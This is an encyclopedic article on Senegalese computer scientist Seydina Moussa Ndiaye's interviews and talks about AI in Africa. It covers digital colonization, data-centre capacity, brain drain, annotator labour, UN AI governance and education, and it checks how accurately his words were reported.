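# Seydina Moussa Ndiaye's talks and interviews on AI's opportunities and risks for Africa

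## Who Ndiaye is and what record exists of his public statements

Seydina Moussa Ndiaye is a Senegalese computer scientist who teaches and studies artificial intelligence (AI) at Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University, Senegal's public online university. From October 2023 to October 2024 he sat on the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General set up to advise on governing AI. He also worked as an expert on the African Union's AI plan. In public he argues that AI could relieve shortages in African health care and farming, but he warns of digital colonization, in which foreign companies hold Africa's data and impose their AI products on the continent, leaving no room for local ones.

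Most of the record of Ndiaye's public statements consists of interviews and short talks, which other people have often edited, translated or summarised. Anyone quoting him therefore has to check whether the wording is his own.

### Career

Ndiaye gave the fullest account of his career to the Senegalese technology magazine Socialnetlink, in *Le Sénégal trace sa voie vers un futur numérique avec l’IA* (2025). He studied mathematics and computer science at Gaston Berger University in Saint-Louis, Senegal, and then at Paul Sabatier University in Toulouse. He discovered AI in the early 1990s, at the end of his first degree. His Senegalese friends in Toulouse did not understand why he chose it and tried to steer him towards databases or business computing. He stuck with AI, partly because of the example of Rose Dieng-Kuntz, a Senegalese researcher who led work on AI at the French computing institute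 INRIA.

France's agronomy institute, INRA, paid for Ndiaye's doctorate. His task was to have a computer work out which operations a farmer should carry out on winter wheat and rapeseed, and in what order. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward, and genetic algorithms, which combine and alter candidate solutions and keep the better ones. He then designed an AI system at INRA in Bordeaux to manage a store of barley grain.

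Ndiaye next worked at two Paris start-ups. At one, where everyone including the director earned the same salary, he helped design a guide that inferred a user's interests and rearranged a website or CD-ROM to match them. The software company Dassault Systèmes later bought the other, which made AI for industry. He returned home in 2006.

*Seydina Ndiaye*, his speaker biography from eLearning Africa, lists his posts in Senegal. He spent ten years at Gaston Berger University and sat on the steering committee that set up the Virtual University of Senegal, since renamed after Cheikh Hamidou Kane. He directs the virtual university's FORCE-N, a digital skills and jobs programme backed by the Mastercard Foundation. He is also president of the Senegalese Association for Artificial Intelligence, which has about sixty members in the country and abroad. A later profile, Fudan University's *Seydina Moussa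 Ndiaye* (2026), adds that he directs a research group on ethical AI policies and systems at the virtual university.

He also coordinated the purchase of Taouey, the national supercomputer, for the ministry of higher education. In the same issue of Socialnetlink, Mathieu Bécue of the French embassy in Dakar described a separate project to bring Taouey into service sooner. The project included a first batch of research computations on health and the environment and some access for start-ups.

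The biography also lists him as a member of the National Digital Council, the steering committee for a state technology park and the board of SENUM SA, the state digital company, and says he spent more than a decade as a software entrepreneur. So Ndiaye has helped to make African technology policy. When he calls for African computing capacity or public money for AI skills, he knows the obstacles firsthand, and he also speaks for institutions that would receive some of the money.

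### The UN body, the African Union strategy and the Compact

Interviewers introduce Ndiaye through his international work more than through his research, and they often get the details slightly wrong.

The Secretary-General announced the High-level Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 to analyse AI and recommend how countries should govern it together. Its members included Ndiaye and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the kind of company he warns about. The body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report on 19 September 2024. The final report made seven recommendations, including an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund.

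UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*, Ndiaye's best-known interview, introduces him as one of 38 members of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The body had 39 members. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 names, and the UN (2024) gave the same figure when it released the final report. The figure of 38 probably comes from an early UN text, which survives in a copy on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse and refers to "up to 38 experts". The list also has 38 names if Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, is left out. Fudan University was still using 38 in July 2026.

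There is similar confusion about when the work ended. The UN convened the group for twelve months, so its work was due to end in late October 2024. When Socialnetlink's interviewer addressed Ndiaye as a current member in May 2025, he replied that the mission had finished the previous October. Yet that same month he spoke at RomeCup, an Italian robotics and AI event, and in the speech as published in Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Global governance for artificial intelligence*, he says he is "honoured to be a member". Any 2025 article that calls him a current member is out of date.

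The Italian foundation also wrongly called him the "African representative" on the body. The official list pairs six members with African countries (Ethiopia, Egypt, Zimbabwe, Senegal, South Africa and Kenya), and all members served in a personal capacity. The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), rests on a majority consensus, with the caveat that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", so a sentence from it can't be assumed to be Ndiaye's opinion.

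His part in the Continental AI Strategy was closer to drafting. The strategy is the African Union's plan for how its member states should develop, use and regulate AI. The French text, *Stratégie Continentale sur l’Intelligence Artificielle*, dates from July 2024 (the cover reads "Juliette 2024", presumably a slip for *juillet*). According to ICEGOV, a conference on digital government, the Union approved the strategy for implementation the same year. Ndiaye calls it the pan-African strategy. In *A roadmap for AI sovereignty in Africa*, Rutkowska's interview with him for the government-learning platform Apolitical, he outlines its fifteen recommendations in five areas: getting the benefits of AI, building expertise, limiting risks, raising investment and cooperating across borders.

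None of the biographical notes specifies which parts he wrote. Fudan University calls him a core expert on both the strategy and an earlier African Union white paper, while UN News says only that he was an expert who helped with the drafting. A news item in Socialnetlink, a magazine that interviewed him, dates the strategy's adoption to 2019. This must be wrong, because Ndiaye told UN News at the start of 2024 that the strategy would appear soon.

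Ndiaye's connection to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology and AI that UN member states adopted in September 2024, is indirect. Governments negotiated the text, and the Advisory Body's role was to feed recommendations into the talks, as UN News' *New UN Advisory Body aims to harness AI for the common good* explained at the body's launch. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #5 Bridging digital divide for Inclusive Growth Under the GDC* (2025) summarizes the compact's five objectives as connectivity, inclusion, data governance, cybersecurity and AI.

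Ndiaye told Socialnetlink that the Compact included the main recommendations. Geo News' *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI* supports this at least in part. It reports that member states passed a resolution creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual global dialogue. These match the body's first two proposals, except that it had asked for the dialogue twice a year.

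### The appearances and what each record can show

Ndiaye also took part in a joint interview for the French public agency Expertise France, *AI has the most benefit in the complex environment of developing economies*. The West African think tank WATHI hosted him as the guest in an online dialogue and later wrote it up in *Technologies, intelligence artificielle, mondialisation et éducation en Afrique de l’Ouest* (2025). In May 2025 he sat on a panel in Nairobi, which the organisers had announced in Africa Soft Power's *Are You Saying “Please” to Your AI?* (2025) and which the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay covered.

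| Date | Event or outlet | Language of the record | Form | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2023 | eLearning Africa conference | English | Session on educational technology | Programme entry and biography |
| By 2 January 2024 | UN News | English | Interview | Question-and-answer text |
| Around 26 March 2024 | Expertise France | English | Joint interview with Maha Jouini | Question-and-answer text |
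| 29 October 2024 | WATHI | French | Online public dialogue | Organiser's summary, ten quotations, video |
| May 2025 | Socialnetlink | French | Magazine interview | Question-and-answer text |
| 7 May 2025 | RomeCup, by Fondazione Mondo Digitale | English | Speech | Organiser's text and video |
| 23 May 2025 | Africa Soft Power Summit, Nairobi | English | Panel | Press retellings with short quotations |
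| 2025 or later | Rutkowska, for Apolitical | English | Interview | Edited question-and-answer text |

The table has no confirmed appearance from 2026. The only session listed on his eLearning Africa page is the one from 2023, though the page carries a banner for the June 2026 conference in Accra. The Fudan profile from July 2026 mentions no talk.

A question-and-answer text is the best evidence of what Ndiaye thinks, because it keeps his reasoning in order and shows what prompted each answer. It is weaker evidence of his exact words. The Apolitical interview was edited, and something must have been left out, because the interviewer asks whether African AI tools matter for addressing "this bias" when the published text hasn't yet mentioned any bias. The Socialnetlink interview is much longer and in French, his working language at the university, so it is the better place to look for where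 he qualifies or reconsiders his views.

Organisers' summaries need more caution. WATHI printed its findings and recommendations separately from ten direct quotations. The findings mention African data held on foreign companies' servers and the need for local data centres, but none of the quotations covers either point. Ndiaye may well have made both points, and he said something close to the first in the UN News interview, but this document gives them only in WATHI's words. Anyone who needs to confirm what he said can check the video.

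Even text in quotation marks may not be Ndiaye's exact words. The page with his RomeCup speech opens with a quoted line about needing a new social contract "today", but the speech printed below it expresses the idea in different words. The passage on collective responsibility has different wording again in Fondazione Mondo Digitale's report on the day, *Pope Francis' legacy at RomeCup 2025* (2025). Translation may explain some of these differences. The gist is the same in all three versions, so it is safe to cite the speech for its argument but unwise to rely on a particular phrase.

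Press reports of the Nairobi panel quote Ndiaye differently on digital sovereignty. BusinessDay quoted him as saying that it is "not only" control of data and infrastructure but also about "framing the technology within our own standards". The Guardian Nigeria's *Experts advocate continental framework for sustainable growth at Africa Soft Power Summit* (2025) omits "not only" and has "in our own terms" instead of "within our own standards". The difference matters because a regulator can write and enforce standards, while "terms" is much vaguer. BusinessDay's longer quotation is the safer one, though it is hard to be certain without a transcript.

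*AI, Inclusion, and Africa’s Voice in the Digital Future* (2025), a follow-up by the summit's organiser, Africa Soft Power, quotes Ndiaye once but doesn't make clear whether he spoke the quoted sentence. The quotation is polished and appears between a summary of his summit message and a link to an article he wrote, so he may have written it instead.

### One interview, many articles

Many of the articles that turn up in a search for Ndiaye's views on AI are copies of one UN News interview. Global Issues ran it on 2 January 2024 as *AI expert warns of digital colonization in Africa* (2024), and Africa Renewal, a UN magazine, ran it the next day as *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024). Two more UN sites also ran it, UN Geneva as *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024) and UNECA as *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*.

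On 20 February the news agency IPS republished the interview from Africa Renewal as *AI Expert Warns of ‘Digital Colonization’ in Africa* (2024). Global Issues then republished the IPS version as *AI Expert Warns of 'Digital Colonization' in Africa* (2024), bringing the number of reprints to six. Africa Briefing paraphrased the interview in *AI expert cautions against digital colonisation threat in Africa*.

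IPS's copy of the UN News text is not quite exact. In the UN News version, Ndiaye says, "The biggest threat for me is colonization." IPS dropped "for me", which turned a personal judgement into a flat statement. Neither version of that answer contains the word "digital", which comes from the headline.

On 5 May 2025, the German news service Table.Media ran an item, *Africa* (2025), under a headline about growing concern over digital colonization. Its quotation from Ndiaye came from the UN News interview of January 2024. He may have been just as worried in May 2025, but the earlier remark can't show that concern had grown since. As evidence, all of these articles count as one statement on one occasion.

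### A remark that belongs to somebody else

The Expertise France interview carries a different risk, that of attributing a statement to the wrong speaker. Ndiaye appears with Maha Jouini, founder of the African Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology, and the two mostly answer different questions. One of them argues that digital sovereignty will let underdeveloped countries escape poverty and reduce their debt, and that without it "we'll experience a digital colonisation". A reader who knows the UN News headline could easily assume that this is Ndiaye.

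Jouini gave that answer, to a question about women and young people that Ndiaye did not take up. The page makes the mistake easier by printing Ndiaye's surname as "Niaye" above one of his replies. Ndiaye was more guarded in that interview. Asked about the UN's development goals, he said AI can speed up some of the work, in education and food supply for instance, but cannot deliver the goals alone, because they also depend on public management and the economy.

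## The 2024 UN News interview and the warning of digital colonization

Ndiaye gives three answers in the UN News interview. The first is about what AI could do for Africa, and the second, about AI's "bad sides", opens with the warning of colonization.

UN News softens the warning a little in its introduction to the interview, where it writes that colonization is a threat if foreign companies keep feeding on African data "without involving local actors". Ndiaye's printed answer does not include this condition, so the phrase is best credited to the editors.

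### The argument step by step

Ndiaye began with the outcome he fears and gave his reasons afterwards. In logical order, the argument runs like this:

1. Multinationals own most of the data that Africa generates.
2. They have built their infrastructure outside the continent.
3. Most African AI experts work outside the continent too.
4. Large AI companies may therefore impose their products across Africa.
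5. Local products will then find no room.

The claims about data, infrastructure and experts describe conditions in January 2024, and anyone with the right figures could check them. The rest is prediction ("we may end up"), and Ndiaye doesn't explain why it would follow from those claims. For example, a foreign company could hold a lot of Senegalese data and still leave the market for a Wolof voice assistant to a firm in Dakar.

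The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN expert group, later described one way digital colonization could happen. It warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data pipelines may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards, its safeguards and how well it fits local needs.

### Data centres and computing power

The claim about infrastructure is well supported. *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) summarises a report by the Africa Data Centres Association. Africa has about 20% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data centre capacity. Its working centres draw 360 megawatts, with another 238 under construction and 656 planned. Completing these projects would more than triple Africa's capacity, but the association expects the continent's share only to hold steady because other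 regions are building so fast.

The association represents the companies that would do the building, but academic researchers report similar findings. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) uses industry listings to put the number of data centres in Africa at about 256, compared with 540 in the United Kingdom. More than half of the African centres are in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Morocco and Egypt. The count depends on which sites are included, and the paper also cites a figure of just over 140 for large shared and cloud-company sites.

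The gap in computing power is probably wider, but the best-known figures don't list Africa's share separately. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China had 15%. Africa shared the remaining 10% with Europe, India, Japan, the Gulf states and the rest of the world.

Tech Economy, a Nigerian outlet, reports that outside South Africa only about a third of existing data centre capacity is fully used. A shortage of customers or reliable electricity may be limiting African hosting as much as a shortage of data centres.

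Foreign companies have also been expanding their infrastructure in Africa. Microsoft opened its first African cloud region in 2019, and Amazon later opened one in Cape Town. Teraco, one of South Africa's large data centre firms, belongs to the American company Digital Realty. So the infrastructure was no longer entirely "outside the continent" when Ndiaye spoke, though Agbeyangi and Lukose find that the specialised chips for training advanced models remain very scarce beyond a few hubs.

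### Who holds African data

Ndiaye said that multinationals *own* most African data. The available evidence is nearly all about where data sit, which is a different matter.

Good evidence supports Ndiaye on where Africa's data is stored. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Economic Report on Africa 2026* finds that foreign data centres store most of it, although the executive summary gives no percentage. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) finds that in the average African country, companies headquartered there host only 3% of the most popular websites, compared with 54.5% in Czechia and 64.8% in Iran. American and European companies host most of the African sites. The paper includes the caveat that a provider's nationality doesn't show where its servers are. Websites are also only a small part of the data that people in a country generate.

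None of this settles who owns the data. A hospital in Dakar that rents storage from an American company keeps its rights over its patients' records, at least on paper, because the contract and the law limit what the company may do with them. Mzekandaba reports that more than 40 African countries have passed data protection laws or set up data protection authorities, but that they often lack the staff and money for enforcement. Ndiaye's wording fits better where a foreign platform, such as a social network or chatbot, collects the data itself and sets the terms for reusing it. The evidence supports the claim that foreign companies hold much of Africa's data, but it does not yet show that they own most of it.

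Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes for data sovereignty and digital Independence* (2026) states that the continent generates less than 1% of global data. This statistic is best not relied on, because it appears in a passage on data centres and may be a mislabelled figure for Africa's share of them.

### Where the AI researchers work

African researchers do emigrate, but Ndiaye's claim that "most" of them do is the hardest of his factual claims to test. One reason, according to Launch Base Africa's *The $250m Researcher* (2025), is that researchers of African origin who succeed abroad are often counted in another country's talent statistics.

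The remaining evidence is indirect. *The Africa AI Language Model Project*, from the mobile operators' association GSMA, warns that a brain drain to Europe and the Gulf is "hollowing out senior expertise". It sets a target of reconnecting a quarter of the African AI professionals who work abroad by 2035, but doesn't say how many there are. Business Today Kenya's *AI Revolution Sparks a New Wave of Brain Drain in Africa* quotes Margaret Ndung'u, then Kenya's minister for the digital economy, as saying that Africans with postgraduate degrees in AI are ten times more likely than their European counterparts to fill data analyst jobs in the global North. That suggests many leave, and perhaps that they take jobs below their training, but a ratio between two groups can't show that most Africans in the field have left.

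The 42% figure in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cannot either, because it describes the migration of top AI researchers worldwide.

*A national study of postdoctoral research fellows in South Africa* (2025) surveyed fellows in all fields about their plans to leave the country. Of those who gave reasons, 23% named a lack of support for research, such as funding, and 16% named better facilities, technology or colleagues elsewhere. Some planned to stay in Africa and go to Nigeria, Kenya or Zimbabwe.

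### Whether local products have found no room

The strong form of the prediction has not come true so far. The issue of Socialnetlink that carried Ndiaye's 2025 interview also profiled Senegalese AI companies, including Andakia, which makes a voice assistant for people digital services usually don't reach. Companies like these can build on open models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and adapt. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that sensitive data can then stay in the country and that the model's maker cannot withdraw access.

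But the underlying models are mostly foreign. By the panel's count, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Local firms have room, though much of it lies in building on other people's technology. Ndiaye seems to have moved towards this view. In 2025 he told Socialnetlink that avoiding dependence on the big technological powers is very difficult, but Africa can reduce it a great deal.

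### People as test subjects

The second half of Ndiaye's answer to UN News is stranger and gets much less attention than the first. He imagined companies combining AI with biotechnology and using Africa as a "Guinea pig" to test the results. Without supervision, he said, there could be tests on humans "with chips" or with enhanced biological components. He said existing rules did not cover some of this and did not work well in practice, so it "could happen without anyone knowing".

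Ndiaye returned to the idea sixteen months later in Socialnetlink, in an answer about regulation. This time he added nanotechnology and a motive. He said to "imagine, for example" that someone combines these technologies with AI to offer a medical treatment and needs to test it at full scale. Unscrupulous people, he said, might be tempted to run the test on African populations if nothing stood in their way. He added that some of the necessary rules would have to be continental or even global. The later version is better to cite because it is plainly a thought experiment and says who would do what, and why.

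Ndiaye gives no actual case in either interview, but the part of his scenario that sounds most conspiratorial, a test that the public doesn't know about, has roughly happened before, without AI. In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic in Kano, Nigeria, the American drug company Pfizer tested the experimental antibiotic Trovan in a trial with 200 sick children. Eleven of them died, some on Trovan and some on the comparison drug. Families said nobody had told them it was an experiment. Pfizer denied wrongdoing, said the disease had caused the deaths, and in 2009 agreed to a $75 million settlement with Kano state. Most people learned of the trial only in 2000, from the *Washington Post*.

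A more recent case involved biometric data rather than medical treatment. The Worldcoin project gave Kenyans cryptocurrency in exchange for scans of their irises. Kenya's government suspended the scanning in August 2023, after several hundred thousand people had been scanned, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered the project to delete the data.

More law exists than Ndiaye's first version implies. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research on people, an ethics committee must approve a study before it starts and participants must give informed consent. The declaration isn't binding by itself, but many countries have written similar duties into law, and Senegal has had a statutory code of ethics for health research since 2009. An implant would not be exempt from such rules just because AI designed it. The weak points are enforcement, as in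 Kano, and products that makers sell as consumer gadgets and never describe as research.

### The annotators

Just before the testing scenario in Socialnetlink, Ndiaye mentioned that African workers are already being exploited in data annotation, the labelling of text, images or sound to train AI. He gave this half a sentence and named no company, but it is far better documented than anything else in his warning.

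The best-known investigation is Billy Perrigo's for *Time* magazine, published in January 2023. Perrigo found that Kenyan workers at the outsourcing company Sama, who labelled passages about violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that the workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour and that its fee also had to cover other costs.

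*Flows Before Borders* (2026), published by the US-based Social Science Research Council (SSRC), describes similar conditions among African workers for technology platforms. They earn a fraction of what their counterparts in Europe or North America earn, work ten-hour shifts under digital surveillance, and develop post-traumatic stress disorder. The publication's main example is Daniel Motaung, who brought a case against Sama and Meta in Kenya. Motaung moderated Facebook posts rather than doing annotation, but the employer, the outsourcing arrangement and the disturbing material were much the same. SSRC calls the Kenyan courts' ruling against Meta unprecedented. The courts decided that Meta can face such claims in Kenya but did not find that it had exploited anyone.

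### Is colonization the right word?

Another Senegalese researcher has since become associated with the same phrase. In April 2026 the French broadcaster RFI interviewed Adji Bousso Dieng, a member of the UN's scientific panel, and Capital Ethiopia reprinted the interview as *AI is fuelling the ‘Digital Colonisation’ of Africa, warns UN Scientist* (2026). Dieng complains that the most powerful AI systems learn mainly from Western data, which do not reflect the diversity of populations, and says that Africa needs local systems.

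Ndiaye objects that foreign companies take too much African data, while Dieng objects that their systems contain too little of it. Both can be right, since a company may store millions of messages in Wolof and train its model on hardly any of them. But giving foreign laboratories more African text would add to Ndiaye's concern even as it eased Dieng's.

An obvious objection to the word "colonization" is that colonial powers conquered land and ruled people who had no say, whereas a ministry that rents servers from Amazon has signed a contract and can leave, at some cost. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, whose book *The Costs of Connection* (2019) did much to spread the related term "data colonialism", accept that today's companies do not use colonial violence. But they argue that colonialism's function persists, because outsiders still appropriate a resource on a vast scale and treat it as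 free to take.

African writers have drawn more specific parallels with colonial rule. Salami (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development*, argues that after independence "another form of colonial rule still dominates the African landscape". In Stanford HAI's *Digital Extractivism in Africa Mirrors Colonial Practices*, the researcher Neema Iyer counts hiring cheap labour under weak labour laws as one kind of extraction, which would include the annotators' work. Financial Afrik's *Qui écrira la mémoire des machines* (2026) compares the present with legal deposit under French rule, when copies of publications from West and Equatorial Africa went to the national library in Paris. The region's printed memory was therefore held outside Africa, much as its data are now.

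A more awkward objection is that the word "colonization" implies a foreign cause, when much of the problem is domestic, even if foreign companies may profit from it. Ndung'u blamed the brain drain largely on low demand for AI specialists within the region. Agbeyangi and Lukose criticise governments that impose heavy taxes and import duties on digital devices. Ndiaye himself complained to Rutkowska that many African AI strategies have not been implemented. The remedies he proposes, shared infrastructure and a continental legal framework, are mostly for African governments to carry out.

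Ndiaye has since explained what he means by "colonization". On 24 September 2026, after all the appearances in the table above, he told the American news programme Democracy Now! that colonialism historically involved control of resources, of knowledge and of "terms of exchange", and that all of this is visible in African AI (*Colonial AI*, 2026). His definition leaves out conquest, so the objection about violence no longer applies. It is also very broad. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most UN member states depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, and by that measure much of Europe would count as colonized too.

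## Talks and public dialogues on global rules, education and language

Ndiaye complains in his talks that most countries have had no part in writing the rules for AI. Countries that depend on AI systems they cannot build or inspect have good reason to care who writes those rules. Ndiaye made this complaint in Rome and Nairobi in May 2025 and returned to the subject in India, Geneva and Shanghai in 2026. His online dialogue with WATHI in October 2024 was mainly about education.

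### The absent countries

Ndiaye told the RomeCup audience that international initiatives on AI involve only seven countries continuously, "while 118 remain excluded", according to Fondazione Mondo Digitale's text of the speech. The numbers come from the advisory body's final report, which looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park safety summit. The G7 members had joined all seven initiatives, 118 countries, most of them developing, had joined none, and nearly 70 others had joined some but not all. Ndiaye's version therefore understates how many countries took part. The count also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all its member states adopted.

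In its summary of Ndiaye's message in Nairobi, Africa Soft Power mentions UNESCO's forum on AI ethics as a way for countries to take part, but adds that many of the most consequential decisions are made elsewhere.

Ndiaye wants to bring in the absent countries mainly because AI has no borders. He told Socialnetlink that events elsewhere can affect Africa, and that the race between technology companies or great powers should not harm the continent. In Rome he said that AI has civil and military uses, changes quickly and is often unpredictable, so UN agencies, governments and companies have to coordinate.

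This is a good argument for giving those countries a say, but a weaker one for expecting their presence to produce rules that work, because the few countries where the leading AI developers are based can refuse to accept them. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

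### How the advisory body worked

Ndiaye cites the UN body as an example of the inclusive process he wants. He told Socialnetlink that the Secretary-General used the first meeting to ask members for recommendations that would let everyone create AI, for the good of all, and leave nobody behind. In Rome he said that the body's 20 women and 19 men came from 33 countries and that more than 1,800 people had applied.

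In the same month, he gave two sets of figures for its consultations. In Socialnetlink he counted over 300 written contributions, more than 100 articles, over 40 consultations across all regions and 18 sessions with sector experts. In Rome he counted more than 250 written contributions, over 350 experts consulted and 18 sectoral analyses, presumably the same 18. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since a total over 300 is also over 250. The Rome figure for written contributions is safer because he broke it down into 150 organisations and over 100 individuals.

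Neither set shows how many contributions came from Africa or whether any changed a recommendation. Ndiaye said the body had tried, "despite limited resources", to include the African, Asian, Latin American and Caribbean countries that are usually left out of big decisions.

In Rome, he also called for a new social contract, an agreement under which people accept common rules in return for common benefits. His version would share AI's benefits and responsibilities fairly, respect human rights, value the autonomy of communities and widen access to what AI offers. He didn't specify who the parties would be or what would happen to a company that broke the contract. The closest he came to describing how it would work was to mention the scientific panel, policy dialogue and global fund that the body had recommended. These might well be useful, but none would oblige a company or a government to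 do anything.

### What the UN has set up since

The UN's scientific panel first met in March 2026. It launched its first report in July at the opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to *AI4D at AI for Good and Geneva AI Week 2026* (Kuria, 2026). Two African researchers, Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende and Vukosi Marivate, were among the panel members who presented the report.

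CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports that the Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The UN has 193 member states, so most of the 118 countries must have attended. That is a big improvement by the measure Ndiaye used in Rome. But Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) points out that the Dialogue is not a regulatory body. The fund has progressed less, since the Global Digital Compact only asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing.

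Ndiaye himself has worked on a different project, a UN-supported network of AI centres that train people and share expertise across borders. At the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, he described how the network fits with the panel and the dialogue. According to the summary of his remarks in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), the panel supplies evidence, the dialogue gives countries a place to discuss it, and the network makes sure that all of them understand AI well enough to take part. Each centre has an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide, and six centres had met in Dakar by then.

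Fourteen countries had nominated institutions by then. When the network formally launched in Geneva on 5 July, it had nearly 30 centres and organisations in 19 countries, according to CGAIG's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, is a founding member. Kuria reports that Ndiaye took part in the launch and spoke about the network at the Global Dialogue. eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) lists UN Web TV recordings of both days, so it should be possible to check exactly what he said there.

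### Shanghai, July 2026

On 17 July, Ndiaye spoke in Shanghai at a roundtable on the network, part of a forum that CGAIG and Fudan University hosted during the World AI Conference. The best record of his views from that week is a written answer in CGAIG's *Meaningful participation requires building AI capacity first* (2026). He argues that when countries' abilities in AI differ widely, "formal participation alone cannot produce a fair dialogue", and that poorer countries first need to be able to understand, build and govern AI.

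I'd be inclined to call this the strongest version of his case.

Exclusion in Rome was a matter of membership, but here even a country with a seat can be unable to participate effectively, because a delegate who can't assess a claim about an AI system has to trust the delegates who can, or the company that made the system. Ndiaye has a stake in the answer, since he helped to coordinate the network and expects its centres to win funding by pooling their talent and local contacts.

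He also praised his Chinese hosts in an interview with the state news site China.org.cn, reproduced in CGAIG's *China's Open Approach Creates New Opportunities for AI Development* (2026). He called China's openness "greatly appreciated by the global south" and a value the country shares with the UN. He hoped that WAICO, the new World AI Cooperation Organization, would help bring countries together.

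WAICO still falls short of Ndiaye's own standard. Only 29 countries signed its founding agreement that week, according to Yicai's *China's Industrial AI Offers Path to Bridging Global Digital Divide* (2026), so it starts with far fewer countries than the Geneva dialogue. If foreign companies can colonize a continent digitally, so can Chinese ones, but neither of his published Shanghai texts raises that possibility.

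He had also expressed admiration for China almost two years earlier, in the WATHI dialogue, when he called the country's early teaching of digital skills "exemplary".

### Students, teachers and resistance

The model of education usually credited to Ndiaye comes from WATHI's summary of that dialogue. According to the summary, West African schools still treat the teacher as the only holder of knowledge, although more and more students look for material online. WATHI proposes a student-centred model in which students build their own knowledge with the teacher's guidance. AI software would identify what each student hasn't understood, suggest material on it and adapt the course, while virtual assistants would take over some of the teacher's work.

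Ndiaye does not describe this model in any of the ten direct quotations, and his quoted remarks on generative AI are more cautious. He said it can help a teacher organise a course, order its parts and prepare assessments, but that people must stay vigilant about how they use it. He also said that bringing AI into education takes experts in teaching as well as in AI.

Ndiaye told Socialnetlink that FORCE-N, the programme he directs, has an online platform that takes the parts of lessons secondary pupils find hardest and explains them differently, with videos, examples and exercises. Pupils can go back over what they missed, though he doesn't mention any AI choosing the material for them.

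Some evidence supports the more ambitious version. In 2024 the World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria, where pupils practised English with an AI chatbot under teachers' guidance. Pupils with a place in the programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test than those without one, a large effect for such a short course. The trial can't show whether the gains last, or whether pupils would make them without the teachers.

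Ndiaye told WATHI that changing an education system is particularly hard because technology moves fast and habits persist. When virtual universities opened in the region, many people doubted that a wholly online model could work, especially for the young. WATHI reports that his university now has more than 70,000 students after twelve years. This shows that the university could survive, but enrolment is weak evidence of how much students learn, which was the more serious doubt.

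In one of his examples, the obstacle was governments' lack of follow-through rather than habits. A regional pilot brought digital boards and projected lessons into classrooms, and teachers received training, but the authorities never extended it.

Some of his colleagues now worry about resistance far more than he seemed to. In October 2026 his university presented a report on generative AI in Senegalese higher education. At a panel held alongside the presentation, the law professor Abdoullah Cissé said that a teacher who claims not to use AI should no longer teach, according to allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026). Cissé, who chairs the committee redesigning Senegal's curricula, would accept a thesis produced in a day with AI if the student could show mastery of its contents. He therefore wants oral exams to be central to assessment. That is a sensible safeguard, but examining tens of thousands of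 online students orally would take a lot of staff.

Ndiaye complained to Socialnetlink that AI courses mostly follow the latest trends in machine learning, and so teach students to use existing methods rather than invent new ones. He wants students to learn the foundations of AI from their first year at university, or even at secondary school, and notes that China starts in primary school.

### Does AI have to wait for electricity?

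Ndiaye told WATHI that poor access to electricity "ne doit pas freiner" (must not hold back) the development of AI in Africa. He said states should work on the power supply at the same time, and that it would be simplistic to delay AI until they have completely solved the problem.

This is hard to dispute as a point about timing. The World Bank and its partner agencies estimate that more than 560 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had no electricity in 2023, and connecting them all will take many years. In the meantime, a university in Dakar can train AI researchers, and a farmer can charge a phone at a shop and ask a chatbot about a crop disease.

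The argument is much weaker for schools. Software that adapts to each pupil needs devices, a connection and power during lessons, and the pupils without them are often already the furthest behind. FORCE-N gives laptops and internet keys to pupils in the last two years of two science streams, but this doesn't solve the lack of power. If AI tutors work, introducing them first in schools with power will widen the gap between pupils there and the rest.

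WATHI's recommendations are stricter than Ndiaye's quotation on this point, making fair digital inclusion, including infrastructure in rural areas, an essential condition for any education reform based on AI. Speakers at the Nairobi summit likewise treated reliable power as a foundation of the digital economy, according to The Guardian Nigeria. Ndiaye's phrase "in parallel" also does not cover the case where a ministry can afford to wire a school or buy it software, but not both. Wiring the school seems the better purchase, since the software is useless without it.

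### Languages and culture

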